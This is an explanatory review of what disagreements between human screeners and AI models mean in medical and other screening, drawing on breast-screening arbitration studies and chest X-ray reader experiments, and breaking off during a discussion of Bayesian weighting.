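# When human screeners and AI models disagree in high-stakes screening

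## What a disagreement between a screener and a model can mean

Screening is a quick first decision about many cases to pick out the few that deserve closer attention. Radiologists screen mammograms for signs of cancer, hotline workers screen reports of child abuse, and judges, employers and banks sort defendants and applicants in a similar way. The screener is the trained person who makes or reviews that first decision. In many of these settings, a statistical model now also gives each case a score, usually an estimate of risk or fit, and the organisation flags cases that score above a threshold it has set. If the screener sees the model's recommendation and decides against it, that decision is called an override. In other settings, the screener and the model assess cases separately. A case on which they reach different verdicts is called discordant, and it may go to arbitration, a further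 human review that settles it.

In a hypothetical clinic, 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a disease. A model scores each X-ray from 0 to 100, and the clinic flags those that score above 30. At that threshold, it flags 80 of the 100 X-rays with the disease and 60 of the 900 without it. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is 840 out of 900, or about 93%. A lower threshold would raise sensitivity and reduce specificity. A radiologist who reads the same X-rays without seeing the scores flags 70 with the disease and 70 without it, for a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of about 92%.

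Each of them flags 140 films, but they are not the same 140:

| | Both flag | Only the model flags | Only the radiologist flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased films | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Healthy films | 30 | 30 | 40 | 800 |

The two middle columns hold the 100 discordant films. What the clinic should do about them depends on why the verdicts differ, and there are six common reasons.

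### Six sources of disagreement

The screener may have private information, meaning facts about the case that the model never receives. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the classic example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared formulas with clinicians. An actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that will put the chance near zero. Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often they were right, and the results have mostly favored formulas. In one meta-analysis of 136 predictions that Recht cites, formulas did better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46% and clearly did worse in fewer than 6%. However, Meehl assumed that both sides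 had the same data, so a screener who does have extra facts is better placed than the clinicians he considered.

People and models can also put different weights on the same facts. A weight is how much a change in one factor moves a judgement when the other factors stay fixed. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess built a parole formula for Illinois from 21 factors, including age, type of offence and work history. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added the scores, so all 21 counted equally. A psychiatrist who gives the offence far more weight than work history will disagree with that formula about a steady worker who did something terrible, even though the psychiatrist and the formula use the same file. Burgess compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. When predicting that a man would violate parole, one psychiatrist was right 30% of the time, while the other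 psychiatrist and the formula were each right 51% of the time. The formula was also slightly better than either psychiatrist at identifying men who would keep to their parole.

Target mismatch is a gap between the outcome a model learned to predict and the question the screener has to answer. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of re-arrest, which designers use as a stand-in because they cannot easily observe the outcome they care about. It also gives a child-welfare example, in which an investigation brings a family help and the family then does well. A model that learns from the good outcome without accounting for the help will tend to screen out families who would benefit from an investigation. A hotline worker who sends an investigator anyway has a good reason to disagree with the model. Records also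 suffer from the problem of selective labels, which means they show outcomes only for cases decided one way, such as defendants whom a judge released. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), most experiments on how people work with models have overlooked the mismatch between labels and what experts want to know.

The screener and the model may also agree about the risk but use different thresholds for flagging a case. Suppose one side treats a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm, and a case has probability *p* of being real. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 5*p* if the case is left alone and 1 − *p* if it is flagged, so that side will flag it whenever *p* is above 1/6. A side that considers the two errors equally bad will flag only above 1/2. If both put the risk at 30%, the first will flag the case and the second will not.

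In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) measured how much disagreement this alone causes among language models. Lin combined 11 models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters, had them screen 189 interviews for depression, and judged their results against a standard questionnaire. Two of the models ranked people almost equally well, each with about an 80% chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one. Yet if both used the same cut-off to screen 100 people, 30 of them true cases, one would flag 24 people and miss 14 true cases, while the other would flag 80 and miss one.

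Lin splits disagreement into a part about how many people to flag and a part about whom to flag. The first part is the difference between the two flag rates, and the second is twice the smaller of the two shares of people flagged by only one rater. In the invented clinic the flag rates are equal, so all 100 disputes are about whom to flag. In Lin's study, pairs of reasonably accurate raters disagreed on 40% of participants, and unequal flag rates accounted for 38 of those 40 points. A common flag rate would still leave much of the conflict, since raters given the same number of places to fill chose differently for 18% of participants. Unequal flag rates can hide differences in how two raters rank people, because a very lenient rater flags almost everyone a strict one does.

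The threshold also determines whether private information has any practical use. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) paired a chest X-ray model with five radiologists, whose readings considerably improved the model's probability estimates. In the tenth of cases where model and radiologist disagreed most, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision 11% of the time with a threshold of 1/2. When false alarms were treated as five times as bad as misses, which puts the threshold at 5/6, it had none in 97% of those cases. The readings contained the same information in both calculations, but they rarely moved the probability across the higher threshold.

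Some disagreement is noise, variation in judgements of the same case that no relevant factor explains. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. On slides with atypia, a borderline kind of abnormality, they agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. Models' judgements are noisy too. Lin kept the interviews the same but reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", and a typical rater changed its verdict on a fifth of the participants.

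A disagreement can also mean that one side is wrong. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) give an example of each side being wrong in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*. One X-ray shows a fresh break at the neck of a girl's thigh bone, which a commercial AI tool marked and at least five of seven radiologists missed. In another, from a 12-year-old boy with no fracture, the tool marked a growth plate near the top of his thigh bone as a break, and none of the radiologists did.

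It is difficult to tell these sources of disagreement apart using only the verdicts. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) compares a model that predicts human experts' decisions with one that predicts later outcomes. When the experts' decisions look inconsistent but the outcome model's prediction is confident, the experts may be deciding badly or responding to information that nobody recorded. Target mismatch may be the cause when the experts nearly always act but the outcome model's prediction favors not acting.

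### How the disputes divide

If both verdicts are yes or no, then in every discordant case exactly one side is right. A simple identity follows. Let *d* be the share of all cases on which the model and the screener disagree, and *w* the share of those disagreements that the model wins. The cases on which they agree add the same amount to both accuracies and cancel out. What is left is *dw* for the model and *d*(1 − *w*) for the human, so:

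model accuracy − human accuracy = *dw* − *d*(1 − *w*) = *d*(2*w* − 1)

In the invented clinic, the model is right on 920 of 1,000 films (92%) and the radiologist on 900 (90%), and they disagree on 10%. If *w* is the share of disagreements in which the model is right, then 0.02 = 0.10 × (2*w* − 1), so *w* is 60%. This matches the table, where the model is right in 20 disagreements over diseased films and 40 over healthy ones. A clinic that always sided with the model because it is more accurate overall would be wrong in 40% of disagreements.

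That 60% depends heavily on *d*. With the same two accuracies, the rate of disagreement could be as low as 2%, if the radiologist makes all of the model's mistakes and a few more, in which case the model is right in every dispute. It could also be as high as 18%, if the two never make the same mistake, in which case the model is right in only 56% of disputes. So the accuracies alone, which are what most studies compare, leave a wide range for the probability that the model is right in a particular dispute. The identity also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A clinic that is more concerned about misses should count its disputes over diseased films separately.

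A less accurate judge can therefore still give a useful second opinion if it makes different mistakes. Some evidence for this comes from tests of general question-answering, which is very different from screening. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its datasets, the questions only the AI got right far outnumbered those only the humans got right. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of people were less accurate overall than either of two AI models, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of eight datasets. In both titles, "complementarity" means that a human and a model do better together than either does alone.

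In the fracture study by Pauling and colleagues, the radiologists were right in most of their disagreements with the AI. The study used 336 X-ray images of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones brittle. Seven radiologists read the images on their own, then again at least eight weeks later with the AI tool's marks in view. In the first round, five or more of the seven disagreed with the AI 86 times, and they were right in 76 of those cases (88%). The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of them and marked one that wasn't there in the other 24. The AI was right in the remaining ten disagreements, which were mostly false alarms by the radiologists.

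The likely explanation is that the tool's makers had not trained it specifically on children with fragile bones, which look odd after repeated breaks and repairs. In an earlier study of children in general, the same product had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 85%. In this study, its sensitivity was 86% and its specificity was 57%, counted by examination.

The 88% may not apply to a typical screener, who is usually one person, because five radiologists who agree are much more reliable than one. The average radiologist was right on 84.6% of images and the AI on 82.1%. If a single radiologist and the AI disagreed on a fifth of the images, the identity implies that the radiologist would be right in only about 56% of the disputes. The study's reference standard, the joint opinion of two senior radiologists, may also favour people with the same training.

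Despite losing those disputes, the AI seems to have helped. The radiologists' average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7% when they could see its marks, while the AI alone scored 74.8%. This counts as complementarity, and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. But the assisted round always came second and there was no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The radiologists also withdrew an average of 35 fracture marks each in line with the AI, and about 16 of those marks had been correct. Some of these mistaken withdrawals may be due to automation bias, which means following a model's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

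### How often experts disagree with one another

A hospital whose radiologists and model disagree on a third of films may be less alarmed once it checks how often two radiologists disagree. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries, with up to 36 readers for a single image. The study also ran three AI models: GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer releases have since replaced, and the medical model MedGemma 1.5. The three rates of disagreement are almost the same overall but differ widely for individual findings.

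| Finding | Human and human | AI and human | AI and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| No abnormality | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |

The row for films with no abnormality is the most troubling. The models agreed with each other about as often as the humans did, but they often disagreed with the humans. A hospital that used a second model to check the first would miss those disagreements. For atelectasis, by contrast, the models disagreed with each other.

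These rates are rough. The human figures come from 300 images and the AI figures from 604 different ones, so differences between the films may explain part of any gap. The 37.6% disagreement rate for pneumothorax is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper, where readers agreed almost perfectly on pneumothorax across a much larger set. The readers were not fully independent either, since they could open the original radiology report after about two minutes.

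Experts also disagree about written cases. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer met a given criterion, yes or no. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians and found that the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the yes/no labels, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was at the level of the individual case, and medical specialty and the dataset's topic labels explained little of it.

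The 81.8% is a share of the variance in labels, not the share of disagreement that is noise. The statistical model had no separate term for the case, so the figure also includes the ordinary difference between answers that plainly meet a criterion and answers that plainly don't. And because no physician graded the same case twice, the data can't separate a physician's particular reaction to a case from a passing mood. It is safer to conclude that differences in physicians' strictness explain very little of the variance here. Smaller panels can look different. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and the gap between the strictest and the most lenient was more than a full standard deviation. An organisation with only three screeners could easily have one who is unusually strict, and a model would then seem to disagree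 with that person far more than with the others.

Language models and people tend to find the same cases hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that when labelling texts, models disagreed with human coders mostly on texts that the coders also disagreed about. Much of that disagreement probably comes from the text or the instructions. In the HealthBench analysis, physicians split on 28.0% of cases when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, against 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. When the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as with no uncertainty. Supplying the missing facts might therefore settle some disputes, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

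## Breast screening and the cancers that arbitrators overruled

Breast screening has a formal procedure for settling disagreements. Cancers that screening misses usually come to light within a few years, so researchers can check who was right. The NHS Breast Screening Programme in the UK invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every three years. In double reading, two trained readers, either doctors or specialist radiographers, look at each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, another expert or a small panel arbitrates. Some centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, to catch false alarms.

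Double reading takes a lot of radiologists' time, and the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. If an AI did the second reading, people would do half as many initial readings. But human arbitrators would still settle disagreements, so the AI could help find a cancer earlier only if they agreed with its decision to recall the patient.

### An AI in place of the second reader

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this arrangement on the records of 50,000 women, 25,000 from each of two London centres. Google made the AI and employed several of the researchers. The study excluded women whose mammograms the tool cannot read, such as those with breast implants, and a few with incomplete records, which left 45,602.

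The researchers compared two ways of handling each mammogram. In the human arm, they used the recorded decisions of the two people who originally read it. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. They then applied each centre's arbitration rule. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the second arbitrated every case that either reader marked for recall.

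Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, made 8,732 new arbitration decisions across both arms. They had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Each pair saw the current mammogram, any mammogram from the previous round, and the human readers' notes. In the AI arm they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its confidence level for each box. Their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

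The study counted a woman as a true case if she was diagnosed with cancer within 39 months of the mammogram. There were 723 such women. The original screening had caught 352 of the cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which caused symptoms after a clear screening result, and 235 were next-round cancers, which were found at the following screening about three years later. Including the later cancers let the researchers test whether the AI could find them sooner. It also brought the overall sensitivities down to about 50%, because many of these cancers were hard or impossible to see at the time.

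In the table, "before" means at least one reader, human or AI, recommended recalling the woman, and "after" means she was still on the recall list after arbitration.

| | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers caught at the original screening | 100.0% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
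| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 44 of the 136 interval cancers and 80 of the 235 next-round cancers, while the human arm flagged 21 and 30. After arbitration, the AI arm recalled 12 interval cancers and 19 next-round cancers, and the human arm recalled 8 and 13. Of all 723 women with cancer, the AI arm correctly recalled about nine more than the human arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI arm did pass the study's main test, which required its sensitivity and specificity each to be no more than five percentage points below the human arm's.

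Arbitration is supposed to dismiss false alarms and keep the cancers. It mostly did so for cancers that the original screening had caught, but the table implies that arbitrators did no better than chance at telling false alarms from cancers that surfaced later. In the human arm, they dismissed about 60% of the false alarms and 59% of the flags on women whose cancers surfaced later. In the AI arm, they dismissed 73% and 75%, respectively.

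This comparison is somewhat unfair to the arbitrators. The later cancers are ones that the original screening did not diagnose, so they exclude nearly all the cancers that a trained person could readily recognise. Even so, a panel's dismissal is poor evidence that the AI was wrong about a subtle case.

Some of the dismissals were probably noise. At the second centre, where arbitrators had originally reviewed every recall, the new panels in the human arm re-reviewed 183 cancers that the original process had caught and dismissed 18 of them without seeing any AI results. The panels may have taken less care because no patient depended on the outcome, and some of the copied notes lacked the location of the suspicious area.

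### What happened to the workload

The AI arm needed half as many screening readings, or 46% fewer after allowing for women whose mammograms the AI could not read. However, arbitrations rose 142% at the first centre, from 891 to 2,158, and 22% at the second, from 2,558 to 3,125.

The different arbitration rules explain much of that gap. The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, so its arbitration rate is also its disagreement rate. Two human readers disagreed on 3.9% of women there, while a human and the AI disagreed on 9.4%. The second centre already sent every recall to a panel, and its readers recalled women more freely, so it had a large arbitration load before the AI was added.

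Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, and estimate a saving in reading time of 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second. But their counts of readings and arbitrations give a saving closer to a third at both centres.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Arbitration in the AI arm removed 117 women with cancer from the recall list. The AI had recalled 93 of them, and only the first human reader had recalled the other 24. The original screening had caught 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were next-round cancers.

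For 84 of the 93 women, experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared. Warren and colleagues compared those places with the AI's boxes.

| What the AI marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas as well | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

The AI's verdict on a woman is the highest score among her boxes. For the 36 women in the last row, it therefore recommended recall because of tissue that had no cancer in it. A panel that looked inside the box and saw nothing suspicious was right about that tissue, but a comparison of verdicts still counts the panel's decision as a mistake and the AI's as correct.

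Some of these detections were luck. The AI drew at least one box on the images of 7% of the women who stayed free of cancer. At the same rate, it would have "detected" about 26 of the 371 later cancers by chance. It flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers, so chance alone doesn't explain the detections. But when the researchers counted only boxes in the right place, those figures fell to 16% and 15%.

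Misplaced boxes seem to be much less common when the cancer is already visible. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025), an AI failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, only 4% of those in the dataset. But in five breasts that the AI would have correctly recalled, it failed to locate four of the eight cancers.

For a clinic deciding how much weight to give the AI's recall recommendations when human readers disagree, the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of cancers. Arbitrators in the London study overruled the AI's recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer and 2,307 without it. About one in 26 of these women had cancer, and in about one in 50 the AI had placed a box on the cancer itself. In comparison, one in five of the women recalled after arbitration in the AI arm had cancer. Accepting every overruled recall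 would have more than doubled the number of women called back.

A recall also doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the cancer. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) reviewed interval cancers in a Swiss programme. In 26.1% of these cases, radiologists had noticed something abnormal at the previous screening and discussed the woman at a consensus meeting. They sent about half of these women for further tests, which found no cancer. They didn't recall the other half, so panels also dismiss cancers when no AI is involved.

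This suggests treating a well-placed mark differently from a misplaced one. If the AI marks a specific area that a reader can examine, a second look at that area may settle the disagreement. If the marked area is clearly harmless, the AI's verdict may still reflect the woman's general risk, but recalling her to examine that area is unlikely to help her. An earlier next appointment might suit her better, and Warren and colleagues mention earlier follow-up for certain groups as one possible use of the AI.

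### Why the panels dismissed correct marks

The hardest dismissals to explain are those of the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer. Misplaced boxes may explain some of the others. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Readers said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm.

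Earlier mammograms are a more likely explanation. The AI did not analyse them, so they gave the arbitrators information it lacked. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. A panel that saw the same patch of tissue on a mammogram from three years earlier may have concluded that it was harmless.

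The earlier images may have misled people in these cases. A suspicious area is reassuring if it has not changed, but these women did have cancer. The evidence is only suggestive. Where there was an earlier mammogram, readers said it had changed their decision in 65.7% of the 93 cases (71% in the paper's discussion), not much more than the 60.0% for the AI arm as a whole. Nobody tested what the same panels would have decided without the earlier images.

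Giving the AI the earlier mammograms might not make it more accurate. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of a different AI on 30,724 examinations. Adding earlier scans made no significant difference to how well it separated women with cancer from women without. Including the scans might still make readers more willing to accept a recall, because they could no longer assume that the AI had overlooked the history. In a survey after the London study, 12 of 21 readers considered the AI unreliable in cases with earlier images. The same number said that it flagged too many calcifications, which are small, often harmless calcium deposits.

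### Second readers who knew they were checking an AI

The London arbitrators always knew when an opinion came from an AI, so the study cannot show whether they would have given a colleague's marks more weight. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Strasbourg designed to address this question.

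Five radiologists and a commercial AI acted as first readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then read every case as second readers and made the final decision, with no arbitration. For each case, the second reader saw either the AI's marks or a colleague's, chosen at random. Whether the second reader was told the source was decided separately at random. Both kinds of marks looked the same on the screen.

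The researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched the radiologists' average, but the AI raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% against 84.5% for the human first readers. This affected the final decisions, which were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did.

Sossavi and colleagues then studied how second readers behaved after AI and human first readings that were equally right or wrong. In these cases, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. The researchers conclude that the radiologists examined the AI's opinions more critically.

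Another possible explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. The comparison includes cases in which the second readers did not know whose marks they were checking, so distrust of AI cannot be the full explanation. The readers were also much better at correcting some of the AI's errors than others, rejecting 63% of its false alarms over large, benign calcifications but only 21% of those over benign masses.

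Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who or what had made the first reading, and 13.6% when they did not. The paper's summary attributes the difference to learning that the first reader was an AI, but the detailed results seem to combine AI and human first readers, so knowing which colleague made the first reading may help just as much.

The extra scepticism may also have done harm. According to Sossavi and colleagues, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The paper's table of all 1,760 double readings, which combines human and AI first readers, also shows 13 dismissed cancers. If both counts are right, the second readers never dismissed a cancer that a human first reader had marked.

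Nearly four in ten of the women in this study had cancer, far more than in normal screening, and the readers were very ready to recall women. After adjusting for the rarity of cancer in normal screening, the estimated recall rate was 208 per 1,000 women when the AI read first and 168 when a radiologist read first, compared with about 40 in both arms of the London study. Readers who expect to find cancer often may respond to an AI's marks differently from readers who see it in a few of every thousand cases.

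### Which cancers each side misses

If AI and human readers miss different kinds of cancer, the type of lesion might help an arbitrator decide which to believe. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) searched 1,829 mammography examinations from six European institutions for cancers on which a commercial AI and human readers had disagreed. They found 26 usable cases, of which the AI had missed 15 and human readers had missed 11. Fourteen radiologists then described what they could see in each.

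The clearest difference was size, with a median of 9 mm for the cancers that the AI missed and 21 mm for those that people missed. This difference was statistically significant. The radiologists described the human-missed cancers as very visible in 26% of their assessments, compared with 17% for the AI-missed cancers. They also reported calcifications more often in the human-missed cancers (27% against 18%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

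The study's definition of a miss may partly explain why people missed the larger and more visible cancers. Several radiologists had originally read each examination, and a cancer could count as missed by humans if just one of them had overlooked it. The group could therefore include obvious cancers that one radiologist missed through brief inattention and that a second reader of any kind would probably catch.

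The Strasbourg data show a similar pattern in size, again with small numbers. The eight cancers that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm, while the 15 that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm. Six of those 15 were invasive lobular carcinomas, which made up only 16% of all cancers in the study.

An arbitrator might reasonably conclude from this that it is only weak reassurance if the AI did not mark a small lesion, and that a larger lesion it did mark should be examined carefully even if the first reader saw nothing. The evidence is too limited for a firm rule, because the 14 radiologists often disagreed about what these images showed and the two studies used different AI products.

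### How live screening settles the disagreements

Nobody could act on the new decisions in the London study, but an NHS service in Aberdeen used an AI's results to recall patients whom its screeners had cleared. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes this study, called GEMINI, which covered 10,889 women screened in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's result. If the AI flagged a case for recall but the readers and any arbitrators had decided against it, two or three arbitrators reviewed the case with the AI's marks in view.

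There were 1,345 such cases, about one woman in eight. The arbitrators recalled 55 of the women, and 11 of those had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers in the same group, so the extra reviews increased the number by about 10%. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration once without being recalled, and the AI's result seems to have led people to correct that mistake.

The AI made more difference in Aberdeen than in London partly because the Aberdeen service kept both human readers, so it lost none of the cancers that a second person would have found. Adding the AI increased reading work by 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the AI in place of the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that no recall was needed. Combined with the extra reviews, this would have kept the 10% gain, left the recall rate about the same and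 cut the number of human readings by up to 31%.

The arbitrators still rejected 96% of the AI's lone recalls. In 53.6% of the rejected cases, the reason they recorded was that the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one. In another 30.2%, the marked area looked benign, and in 7.0% it was a calcified blood vessel. Most of the remaining cases involved scars or other effects of surgery, areas that doctors had already investigated, or marks where the arbitrators could see no lesion.

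Arbitrators finished nine in ten reviews in less than a minute. Reviews of under 30 seconds led to a recall less than 1% of the time, and longer reviews led to more recalls, probably because arbitrators spent more time on the images that worried them. Quick reviews were not always careless, since seven of the 11 cancers came from reviews of under a minute.

We don't yet know how many of the 1,290 rejected recalls were mistakes, because the three-year follow-up is incomplete. If the rate were similar to London's, about 40 to 50 of these women would turn out to have cancer by their next screening. This estimate is rough because Aberdeen used a different AI and its arbitrators saw only women whom routine screening had already cleared.

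A much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, according to the Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026). Press reports put its size at nearly 700,000 women, but the trial's page, the University of Warwick's *Information for the public*, lists a target of 660,000 at about 30 centres across the UK. Women can opt out, and at least one human expert will look at every mammogram.

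The trial compares ordinary double reading with two ways of using AI. In one, the AI replaces the second reader, as in the London study. In the other, the AI first sorts the mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer. One person then reads those with a low likelihood and two people read those with a high likelihood, with the AI's result available to them. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), adds that human arbitrators, who will be free to overrule the AI, will review disagreements and every case in this second group that the AI rates as very likely to be cancer.

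The researchers will randomly assign a reading method to each clinic day and one AI product to each centre. They will look for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, about the same gain as in Aberdeen, and no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will also count arbitrations.

The first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. It can show whether screening detected more cancers in the AI groups, but not how many women with cancer the arbitrators decided not to recall. Counting those women requires at least three years of follow-up, and enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so a full count is unlikely before the end of 2031.

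## Radiologists and AI on chest scans

Mammogram arbitrators had to decide in each case how much weight to give an AI's mark relative to what they saw themselves. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, provides a benchmark for that judgement. An experiment on chest X-rays measured how far radiologists depart from Bayes' rule, and records from an American hospital system show how often they overrule an AI in daily work.

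### How far an AI's opinion should move a reader

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in patients with the disease than in patients without it. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

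log-odds after seeing the AI's result = log-odds from the reader's own judgement + log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result)

Suppose 10% of a hospital's chest X-rays show an airspace opacity, a cloudy patch where fluid, pus or blood may have filled part of the lung. For one X-ray, a radiologist estimates a 40% chance of an opacity and an AI model estimates 30%. The simple average of the two estimates is 35%.

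The correct combined probability would be 72% if the two judgements were independent, meaning that the radiologist's opinion didn't help predict the AI's among patients with the disease or among those without it. The AI's result raised the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:7, a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.9. Adding the natural logarithms of the radiologist's odds, 2:3, and this ratio gives −0.41 + 1.35 = 0.94, which corresponds to 72%. This is higher than either estimate because the radiologist and the AI each found something that raised the probability well above 10%.

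But both estimates come from the same film and may reflect the same faint shadow. If so, combining them as if they were independent would count the shadow twice. The correct likelihood ratio compares patients with and without the disease only among films that this radiologist would rate at 40%. Suppose that, among these films, the AI gives a score near 30% to 10% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it, because it usually scores real cases higher. The likelihood ratio is then 2/3, which lowers the odds from 2/3 to 4/9, or a probability of 31%. The same AI result should therefore lower the radiologist's estimate by nine points instead of raising it by 32.

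The source of the radiologist's suspicion therefore matters. If she reached 40% because the patient's notes, which the AI was not given, mention a fever and a persistent cough, the two judgements are closer to independent. The AI's 30% is then probably a reason for her to raise her estimate.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, compared professional radiologists' behavior with the behavior Bayes' rule prescribes. The study used the records of 324 patients from Stanford University's hospitals, none of whom had an earlier chest X-ray on file. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In some cases they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

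The AI, CheXpert, used only the image. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its output. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 different patients, 15 with each combination of information. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, read each of 60 patients four times, once with each combination, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two groups made it possible to see how the same radiologist's opinion of the same film changed.

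Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to assess every patient. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. Error was the difference between a participating radiologist's stated probability and this verdict, scored as 1 for present and 0 for absent. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacities, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

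Seeing the clinical history reduced the average error by 4.0%. Some of this gain may have come from having the same information as the expert panel, which had also seen the history. Seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to the average error, even though the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling positive cases from negative ones. It gave a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one 85% of the time. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time.

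The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Their own probabilities were 18.3% closer to the predictions when they could see them. They did not seem to distrust the AI, since only 16% said afterwards that it was inaccurate. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of them a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference.

The average combines benefits and harms that cancelled out. The AI's predictions helped when they put the probability of a condition near zero, and did harm when the probability was intermediate. They also improved the assessments of radiologists who were uncertain, and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident, and usually right, that nothing was there.

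### Why good advice did not help

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a version of Bayes' rule that has two weights:

reported log-odds = *d* × own log-odds + *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's result)

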